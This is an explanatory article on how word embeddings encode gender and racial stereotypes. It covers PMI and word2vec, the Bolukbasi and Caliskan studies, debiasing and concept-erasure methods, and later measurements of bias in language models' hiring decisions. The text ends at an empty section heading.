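# Stereotypes in word embeddings and the bias tests for language models that grew out of them

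## How word embeddings are built from text

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. A program learns each word's vector from the words that occur near that word in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, so software can use the table as a kind of dictionary. By 2016 researchers were using embeddings to rank web pages, parse CVs and detect the sentiment of a text.

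Two studies then showed that embeddings contain social associations as well as dictionary meaning. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found gender stereotypes in an embedding trained on Google News articles. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) found associations about gender, race and age in an embedding trained on web text, and psychologists had already measured the same associations in people. Nobody had entered these associations by hand. They came mostly from how often words appeared near each other in the training text.

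### From neighbours to numbers

The idea behind embeddings dates from the 1950s, when the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that synonyms such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* tend to appear near the same words, such as *eye* and *examined*. The distributional hypothesis is the more general claim that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of *ongchoi* in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Someone who doesn't know the word reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Because they have seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar contexts, they correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

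A program can make the same guess by counting. For each word in the corpus, it counts the words that fall within a window of, say, four words on each side. It stores the counts in a table with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *cherry* has *pie* in its window 442 times and *data* 8 times, while *digital* has *pie* 5 times and *data* 1,683 times. The width of the window matters somewhat. With two words on each side, the words most similar to *Hogwarts* are other fictional schools, while with five they are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

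Raw counts are misleading because common words occur near most other words. The usual correction is to measure how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 word-neighbour pairs, *nurse* is the word in 1,000 pairs, *she* is the neighbour in 10,000 and *he* is the neighbour in 20,000. Since *she* is the neighbour in one pair in a hundred, *nurse* would occur with *she* 10 times by chance, and with *he* 20 times. If the actual counts are 40 and 10, *nurse* occurs with *she* four times as often as expected by chance, and with *he* half as often.

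| Neighbour | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed | Ratio | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 10 | 40 | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| he | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 |

The last column is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected. For a word *w* and a neighbour *c*, with # for a count and |D| for the total number of pairs, it is

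$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each increase of 1 doubles that frequency relative to chance. If *nurse* had appeared with *he* 20 times, the raw count would still have been only half the count for *she*, but the PMI would have been 0, indicating no association with *he* either way.

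According to the textbook's appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, negative PMI values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, and very rare words tend to get very high scores. In the invented corpus, a word that occurs only once, beside *nurse*, scores about 10, far above *she*. Pairs that never occur score minus infinity, because that is the logarithm of zero. A common fix is to replace every negative value with zero. In the example, this would erase the shortage of *he* around *nurse* but keep the surplus of *she*.

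The last step is to compress the table. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from English Wikipedia. With a vocabulary that size, each row of the table has 189,533 entries, most of them empty. Standard linear algebra (singular value decomposition) can find the few hundred dimensions that best reproduce the whole table. This saves space and also lets the vectors reflect similarities that the full table misses. In the full table, *car* and *automobile* are separate columns, so a word seen near one looks unrelated to a word seen near the other. With only a few hundred dimensions, columns with similar patterns have to share dimensions. Caliskan and colleagues write that this step substantially amplifies the signal in simple co-occurrence, and they cite pilot work in which raw probabilities gave much weaker results.

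The two best-known embedding methods produce similar results in different ways. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns vectors directly from the text, without building a table of co-occurrence counts. Its most used variant starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it processes the text. When *apricot* appears beside *jam*, it moves the two words' vectors closer together and moves the vector for *apricot* away from those of a few randomly drawn words, such as *Tolstoy*. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour.

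Users liked the results and did not really know why the method worked. Levy and Goldberg wrote down the quantity that the training maximises, set its derivative to zero and solved. At the optimum, the product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector is

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

where *k* is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. So word2vec is compressing the PMI table, shifted by a constant. The constant is harmless for present purposes. With *k* = 5 it takes about 2.3 off both numbers in the *nurse* example and leaves the gap of 3 between *she* and *he* where it was.

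This result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, and in practice they aren't. With *k* = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that the trained vectors were 31% away from the best possible value of the objective at 100 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. When the vectors can't fit every pair accurately, training favours the frequent ones.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, starts from the table of co-occurrence counts. It fits the logarithms of the counts and gives each word one extra adjustable number. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites a finding that these extra numbers closely track how common each word is. PMI is, up to a constant, the log of two words' joint count minus the log of each word's frequency, so GloVe too seems to compress a variant of PMI.

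The engineer's own opinions have little influence on this process. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada and colleagues (2025) calculated the final vectors for a simplified family of such methods from the corpus statistics and training settings alone. With word2vec itself, two runs on the same text can produce different vectors, and a single document can change the result considerably. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend that anyone studying associations in a particular corpus train several embeddings on resampled documents and average the results.

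### Comparing vectors

The standard measure of how similar two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To get it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(\vec v,\vec w)=\frac{\vec v\cdot\vec w}{|\vec v|\,|\vec w|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Frequent words have longer vectors and would look similar to everything if the dot product were not divided by the vectors' lengths. Even with raw counts in only three columns (*pie*, *data* and *computer*), Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, compared with 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

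Differences between vectors also carry information. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the one for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*. Similarly, *Paris* minus *France* plus *Italy* is close to *Rome*. The PMI table explains much of this. A context word such as *crown*, *beard* or *throne* appears with *king* more or less often than with *queen*, by some ratio. If that ratio is about the same for *man* and *woman*, and this holds for context words across the vocabulary, then after taking logarithms, the row for *king* minus the row for *queen* is about equal to the row for *man* minus the row for *woman*.

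Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, turned this into a model. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not), each of which affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. PMI is then a sum with one term per attribute, and the analogy holds exactly. Real text only approximates this, though the model agrees well with co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. The model also explains why the analogies survive even if one deletes from the data every co-occurrence of *man* with *woman*, *king* with *queen* and so on. The difference between masculine and feminine words is spread across their co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary, rather than stored in a few pairs.

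The arithmetic is less reliable than it appears from the famous examples. The word nearest to the computed point is usually one of the three input words or a variant of it, so programs have to exclude those explicitly. The arithmetic also works much better for some relations, such as countries and capitals, than for others. Bolukbasi and colleagues still found it useful. The *homemaker* in their title is an answer to one of these analogy puzzles, and their gender direction is the line along which pairs like *she* and *he* differ most.

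### Why phrase counts mislead

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why stereotypes can't be found simply by counting how often a word such as *nurse* follows *male* and how often it follows *female*. Writers use *male nurse* several times more often than *female nurse*, and *female quarterback* many times more often than *male quarterback*. Counting would therefore wrongly rank nursing as a more masculine occupation than playing quarterback.

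The counts of which words appear together are accurate, but people tend to mention what is surprising and leave out what they expect, which researchers call reporting bias. A writer who assumes that nurses are women has no reason to write *female nurse*, so the stronger the assumption, the less often the phrase appears.

In the embedding, *nurse* is nonetheless closer to *female* than to *male*. The cosine between two words depends on whether they have similar neighbours, which linguists call second-order co-occurrence, and not only on how often they appear side by side, which is first-order co-occurrence. (*Wrote* is a first-order associate of *book* and a second-order associate of *said*.) The phrase *male nurse* adds to one cell in the row for *nurse*, but the row has a cell for every word in the vocabulary, and the values in many of these columns differ between words for women and words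 for men. An earlier analysis of Wikipedia, which Bolukbasi and colleagues cite, found *husband* significantly more often in articles about women and *baseball* more often in articles about men. If the sentences around *nurse* resemble the sentences around *woman* in enough of these small ways, the two vectors end up close despite phrases like *male nurse*. Bolukbasi and colleagues say only that embeddings may get around reporting bias "in some cases". That seems right, since an assumption that leaves no trace in the text would leave none in the vectors.

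### One vector per word

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The rodent and the computer accessory therefore share the vector for *mouse*. Contextual models, such as ELMo, BERT and the GPT series, compute a word's vector from the sentence around it, so *mouse* gets a different vector beside *cheese* than beside *keyboard*. ELMo and BERT did not appear until 2018, so static embeddings were still standard at the time of the two studies.

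They were also very easy to use. The Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined covers 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers each, and anyone could download it and use it in a program. Caliskan and colleagues took a ready-made GloVe table, which its makers had trained on 840 billion words of web text with a ten-word window. They did so partly for impartiality and partly because a bias in a table already in circulation could affect real applications. Static embeddings were also convenient for researchers because they are fixed. Anyone with the file can compute the cosine between *nurse* and *she* and get the same number, without first choosing a sentence to put the words in.

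### The Implicit Association Test and the word "bias"

Caliskan and colleagues took their list of human associations from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as fast as possible with two buttons. In one round, one button is for flowers (*daisy*, *iris*) and pleasant words (*love*, *laughter*), and the other is for insects (*flea*, *spider*) and unpleasant words (*abuse*, *hatred*). In another round, flowers share a button with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people are slower in that round. The test uses the difference in reaction time to measure how strongly they associate flowers with pleasantness. In the original experiment, with 32 participants, the difference between the average (log-transformed) times was 1.35 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally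 call 0.8 large.

Experimenters can replace the flowers and insects in the Implicit Association Test with any two groups, such as names common among white Americans and names common among Black Americans. The associations they measure often differ from what people report about themselves. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts this method to embeddings, using cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

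Flowers and names go through the same test, so the word "bias" needs a definition. Caliskan and colleagues use it in the machine-learning sense of prior information, which they call "a necessary prerequisite for intelligent action". They call a bias stereotyped when it derives from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and an action prejudiced when it is based on a stereotyped bias. The 2 and the −1 in the *nurse* example are bias in the sense of prior information, whether or not they do harm. They are a stereotype if associations of that kind are known to lead people to treat men and women unfairly. A table of numbers cannot be prejudiced because it takes no actions, but a search engine built on it can act with prejudice. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine one ranking two near-identical web pages of computer science students and putting John's above Mary's because the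 vectors for male names lie closer to computing terms.

Narayanan classified biases slightly differently in Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 blog post about a draft of the paper. Some are innocuous, some are facts about the world, such as the gender gap in many occupations, and some are prejudices. Narayanan wrote that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart, and also that "bias is meaning", so removing bias from an embedding necessarily damages it. In the comments, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that *nurse* may well correlate with *female*, but that this is not part of the word's meaning. Joanna Bryson, one of the paper's three authors, replied that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use, but granted that "all bias is meaning" might go too far.

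Counting cannot settle that argument, because a word's row in the table mixes what belongs to its definition with what merely tends to accompany it. Narayanan and Bolukbasi and colleagues also disagreed about what to do in practice. Narayanan advised leaving the vectors alone and controlling how a system acts on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought that one could separate definition from association inside the vectors, and take the femaleness out of *receptionist* while leaving it in *queen*.

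## Evidence from vector geometry and crowd ratings

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to know whether the geometry of the Google News embedding matches what people regard as stereotypes. They kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters from the embedding's 50,000 most frequent entries, which left 26,377, and scaled every vector to length 1. Ten US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each item. The researchers asked about stereotypes in the workers' culture rather than the workers' own views, because stereotypes vary less from person to person and may be easier to report.

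### Occupations on the she–he line

The simplest test places each occupation on the line that runs from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *librarian* are near the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper*, *philosopher* and *captain* are near the *he* end. Crowd workers rated the same occupations as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the positions and the ratings, which would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.51. The positions therefore match the ratings to a fair extent, with many exceptions.

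Bolukbasi and colleagues then placed the occupations on the same line in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The two embeddings' rankings correlated at 0.81, so the pattern is not specific to word2vec or to news writing.

A single pair of words is a noisy measure of gender because gendered words can have other meanings. *Man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and people can *grandfather* a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including *she–he*, *woman–man*, *daughter–son* and *Mary–John*, and subtracted one vector from the other in each. They then computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the single line that captures the most variation among them. This component, the gender direction *g*, accounted for most of the variation, far more than the first component of ten random vectors would.

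Crowd workers also listed words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. Checking whether each word is closer to *she* or to *he* classified 92% of the first list correctly and 89% of the second. This comparison therefore doesn't distinguish definition from stereotype, and anyone who wants to remove only the stereotypes has to supply that distinction separately.

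Ben Schmidt had come to much the same idea independently. In a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015), he trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of professors and removed the *he–she* and *man–woman* directions from every word, including *she* and *he*. This moved *guy* from the 1,826th most similar word to *she* to about the sixth, and *arrogant* and *cocky* became close neighbours of *bossy*. Schmidt was exploring how students write about men and women, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted an embedding that software could still use, so they needed to keep gender in words like *queen*.

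### Analogies

Instead of supplying three words and asking for the fourth, Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only *she* and *he*, and searched for pairs of words *x* and *y* whose difference points in the same direction:

$$S(x,y)=\cos(\vec{she}-\vec{he},\ \vec x-\vec y)\quad\text{if } |\vec x-\vec y|\le 1,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

The limit on length keeps out pairs of words that have little to do with each other. Workers judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and, separately, whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They found 72 appropriate, such as *queen–king*, and 29 stereotyped, such as *nurse–surgeon* and *sewing–carpentry*. The other 49 were neither. The stated threshold was five workers out of ten, but the published ratings give these totals only with a threshold of six. A threshold of five gives 74 appropriate pairs and 37 stereotyped ones.

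The analogy in the paper's title came from the ordinary three-word puzzle, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual code excludes the input words from the possible answers, so it could not have returned *computer programmer* however neutral the vectors were. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this rule, ran the query again on the Google News vectors, and got *computer programmer*. Likewise, the query "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" returns *nurse* with the rule and *doctor* without it.

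But *computer programmer* is about as poor a sign of fairness as *homemaker* is of bias. Without the rule, the method also tends to answer that *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *king*, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%.

Small technical choices, such as vocabulary size, also change the answers. When Nissim and colleagues used the pair-scoring formula to find a partner for *doctor*, they got *nurse* from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *midwife* from 50,000 and *gynecologist* from 100,000. People also choose which answers to publish. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards and still found examples that seemed to confirm a bias. They reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*, but their actual result was that *caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*.

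None of this affects the occupation results, because each occupation can fall anywhere on the line and the correlation of 0.51 uses all of them. The 150 generated pairs are partly affected. Nobody picked the words, but the formula gives a score of zero to a word paired with itself, so it always produces a contrast. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as proof that embeddings encode human biases, but they don't dispute that embeddings do encode them.

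### Direct and indirect bias

To measure bias without a crowd, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined two quantities. Direct bias is how far words that ought to be neutral lean along the gender direction. For a set *N* of such words, it is

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(\vec w,g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. With *c* = 1 it is the average absolute cosine, and with *c* = 0 any nonzero cosine counts as 1. For 327 occupations and *c* = 1, the result was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but the number is modest, since a random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05. The better evidence is which occupations lie at which end of the gender direction, which the crowd ratings tested.

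Indirect bias is the part of the similarity between two neutral words that comes from gender. To find it, one removes the gender component from both vectors, rescales them to length 1, and sees how much their similarity has changed. If $w_\perp$ is what remains of *w* without its gender component, then

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{|w_\perp|\,|v_\perp|}}{w\cdot v}$$

An invented embedding with three dimensions makes this easier to follow. Let *g* = (1, 0, 0), so that the first number in each vector is its gender component. Let *nurse* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *receptionist* = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Both have length 1, so their similarity is the dot product:

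0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.872

Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.64, 0.48). Rescaled to length 1, these become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), and their similarity is 0.8. The indirect bias is (0.872 − 0.8) / 0.872, or about 8%.

In the real embedding, gender's share of the similarity between two words can be much larger. *Receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, and by this measure gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. For *pitcher*, which has an obvious connection with softball, the figure is −1%.

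### Hard debiasing

The 2016 remedy begins with a list of words meant to keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 for the full vocabulary of 3 million. They treated all other words as neutral, including doubtful cases such as items of clothing. Hard debiasing then has two steps.

The **neutralise** step subtracts the gender component from the vector of every neutral word and rescales the result to length 1. This is the same operation as in the example, so *nurse* becomes (0, 1, 0) and *receptionist* becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6).

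**Equalising** makes the two words in each gendered pair identical except for gender. This is necessary because such pairs also differ in other ways. *Babysit*, for example, is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and some of that difference would remain after the first step. Suppose that *grandmother* is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *grandfather* is (−0.8, 0.36, 0.48). The neutralised *nurse* then has a similarity of 0.6 to *grandmother* and 0.36 to *grandfather*. Equalising replaces the last two numbers in both vectors with their averages, 0.48 and 0.24. It also sets the first number to 0.84 for *grandmother* and −0.84 for *grandfather*, which brings the lengths back to 1. *Nurse* now has a similarity of 0.48 to both.

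Equalising also erases some useful differences between words. For example, one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* one. Bolukbasi and colleagues offered a softer version that stays closer to the original vectors, but it removed less of the bias.

Crowd workers rated 150 new *she–he* analogies generated from the embedding after hard debiasing, and the share judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The debiased embedding completed "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" with *physician* instead of *nurse*. It seemed as useful as before. Its scores on two tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

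Much of the fall in stereotyped analogies follows from the procedure itself. Neutralised words have a gender component of zero, so the difference between any two of them also has none, and the pair scores zero as a *she–he* analogy. *Nurse–surgeon* therefore cannot reappear on the list. All nine stereotyped analogies that remained, including *hostess–bartender* and *maid–housekeeper*, contain a word that the procedure does not neutralise. The test shows that the procedure removed the gender direction from the other words, but it cannot detect gender information elsewhere in the vectors.

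### What hard debiasing leaves behind

In the invented embedding, debiasing removed the link that *nurse* and *receptionist* had to *she*, but it only lowered their similarity to each other from 0.872 to 0.8. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this happens throughout the real embedding. Most pairs of words keep roughly the similarity they had, so words that had the same gender bias stay close together.

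They ran three main tests on the debiased vectors, using the original embedding to decide which words had been male-biased or female-biased. In the first, an algorithm sorted the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words into two clusters without information about gender. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict whether 4,000 others had been male-biased or female-biased. In the third, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours (about 100) had been male-biased, and compared this with the profession's original position on the *she–he* line.

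| Test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Correlation between a profession's position and its male-biased neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Some of this persistence is harmless. The most biased words include *bra* and *petite* on the female side and *rookie* and *training camp* on the male side, and an algorithm could partly separate those by topic, as clothing and sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male but are similar for good reasons. But Gonen and Goldberg describe a practical danger that remains. A program that learns to screen CVs from a company's past, biased decisions can disadvantage women even if the word *she* never appears, if words typical of women's CVs still lie close together.

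### Later methods for removing a direction

One response was to remove more directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that gender information occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, many of which nobody would think to name. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to tell male-biased from female-biased words, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process on what is left.

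After 35 rounds on a GloVe embedding, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the two gender clusters had almost disappeared. Both learning the directions and removing more of them helped. Removing ten learned directions left a classifier with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs like *she–he*. But a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The correlation between professions' original bias and that of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

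The 35 rounds were unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) argues that a single well-chosen projection protects about as well against linear classifiers and disturbs the rest of the space less. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that linear classifiers do no better than guessing if and only if the groups have the same average vector. They also derived a formula for the smallest edit that makes the averages equal.

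Equal averages can still leave gender detectable within a profession. Suppose one number in the vectors of people's biographies is higher for nurses than for surgeons, and a larger share of women than men are nurses. This raises women's overall average relative to men's. For the two averages to be equal, women must score lower than men within at least one of the professions, and that difference is a clue to gender. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a general version of this conflict and found such leftover clues in image embeddings after applying LEACE.

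Other researchers have tried to remove the gender information that linear methods miss. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a neural network to compress each vector into a form that is independent of gender but can be combined with the gender to rebuild the original. On biographies processed by BERT, this cut the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset. A classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier method at the same level of erasure. The theoretical guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is rarely true of occupations, and Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

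Researchers have also applied the 2016 idea inside large language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which candidates to interview, using CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture.

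These differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what the occupational stereotypes in the Google News embedding would suggest. All 22 gender biases listed in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) links the pattern to alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That training shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher hiring odds for women and Black candidates, and the representation of disability towards lower odds.

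A bias direction can be removed from a model whichever group the bias favours. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's internal vectors for each of two groups and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. As the model read a CV, they moved every vector along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. Setting the vectors' component in this direction to zero, as neutralising does, had badly damaged some of the models. In the four open models they edited, the differences in interview rates fell to typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

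The edit also worked when a CV gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. This suggests that the directions captured more than the names used to find them. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description. The experiments also measured hiring decisions rather than the word associations that Gonen and Goldberg examined. Karvonen and Marks note that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

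## Evidence from human association tests and population records

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to collect their own ratings of which associations people regard as stereotypes, whereas Caliskan and colleagues used associations that psychologists had already measured with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Caliskan and colleagues also took their word lists from published studies, so they could not pick words to get the result they wanted. They ran ten tests on pretrained GloVe embeddings.

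### How the Word Embedding Association Test works

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as male and female names, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. For a single target word *w* and attribute sets *A* and *B*, the association is

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

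This is positive if *w* is closer on average to the words in *A*. The test statistic adds up the associations in the first target set, *X*, and subtracts those in the second, *Y*:

$$s(X,Y,A,B)=\sum_{w\in X}s(w,A,B)\;-\;\sum_{w\in Y}s(w,A,B)$$

To see how easily chance could produce such a difference, one pools the target words and divides them into two equal sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a larger statistic than the real one:

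$$p=\Pr_i\,[\,s(X_i,Y_i,A,B)>s(X,Y,A,B)\,]$$

(The paper's prose describes a reshuffling of the attribute words, but its formula reshuffles the target words.) Finally, the effect size *d* is the gap between the two sets' average associations, $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$, divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the associations over all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

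Suppose that *John* and *Paul* have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with career over family, and *Amy* and *Lisa* have −0.04 and −0.08. The test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, a gap of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.073, so *d* is about 1.9. The maximum *d* is 2, when all the words within each set have the same association.

Even so, this result can't be statistically significant. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, counting which pair comes first. No split scores higher than the real one, so the formula as written gives a p-value of 0, but researchers usually count the real split too, which gives 1/6. The actual career test has eight names in each set, which allows 12,870 splits, so its p-value can fall below 0.0001.

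Dividing all four associations by ten would leave *d* at 1.9, because the gap and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the gap is.

### Results beside the human ones

Caliskan and colleagues found every association they tested for. They repeated the tests on the word2vec table built from Google News, a smaller body of text.

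| Target words | Attribute words | IAT | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
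| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across the two columns, so the fourth row does not show that web text is more than twice as sexist as the average person. The IAT effect size depends on variation in people's reaction times, whereas the WEAT effect size depends on variation among words, because an embedding has no participants. A WEAT score of 1.81 means that the association scores of the eight male names and the eight female names hardly overlap. The direction of the association is the same in both columns for every GloVe result.

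The word2vec results are less uniform. The age association disappeared, and the one for racial names fell to what psychologists call a medium effect. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to rare words, especially names, whose vectors are noisier in a smaller corpus. Eighteen of the original 50 African American names had already been too rare to use in the GloVe test, so the researchers dropped them and deleted 18 European American names at random to match.

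Two of the ten tests had no IAT counterpart. They used names from a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 otherwise identical CVs to employers. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. In the GloVe table, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This fits the idea that implicit associations influenced the employers, but nobody measured the employers' associations.

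### Comparison with population records

Some associations reflect facts about the world. To measure these, Caliskan and colleagues devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives each word its own score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\vec w,\vec x)}$$

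Here *A* contains female terms and *B* male terms, and the researchers tested whether the scores predict a statistic about the words. For 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For 50 names that both men and women have, such as *Kelly* and *Jesse*, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. The occupations had to be single words, so the researchers shortened titles such as *chemical engineer* to *engineer* and dropped those they could not shorten this way.

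A correlation of 0.90 does not show whether embeddings contain any occupational stereotype beyond the makeup of the workforce. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, using crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. For each occupation, they calculated how much more male or female its vector was than its workforce would predict, and did the same for its crowd rating. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.81. So when people's stereotype of a job differs from the makeup of its workforce, the embedding tends to differ in the same direction.

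Garg and colleagues also compared embeddings of American text from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The average gender bias of occupations moved towards zero from the 1950s, as women's share of those occupations rose. But occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to words for men in every decade. The gender associations of adjectives changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included *barbaric* and *monstrous* in 1910, and *passive* and *sensitive* in 1990.

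The embeddings agreed less closely with old surveys. Survey ratings of adjectives as masculine or feminine from 1977 and 1990 accounted for as little as 10% of the variation in the embeddings. The method also couldn't cover Black Americans, because they share too many surnames with white Americans.

Molly Lewis and Gary Lupyan compared languages in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (2020). The more strongly a language's embedding linked men with careers and women with family, the stronger this association tended to be among its speakers on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). People may pick up the association from their language, or write in ways that reflect an association they already have, and the correlation doesn't show which.

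### Removing documents and retraining

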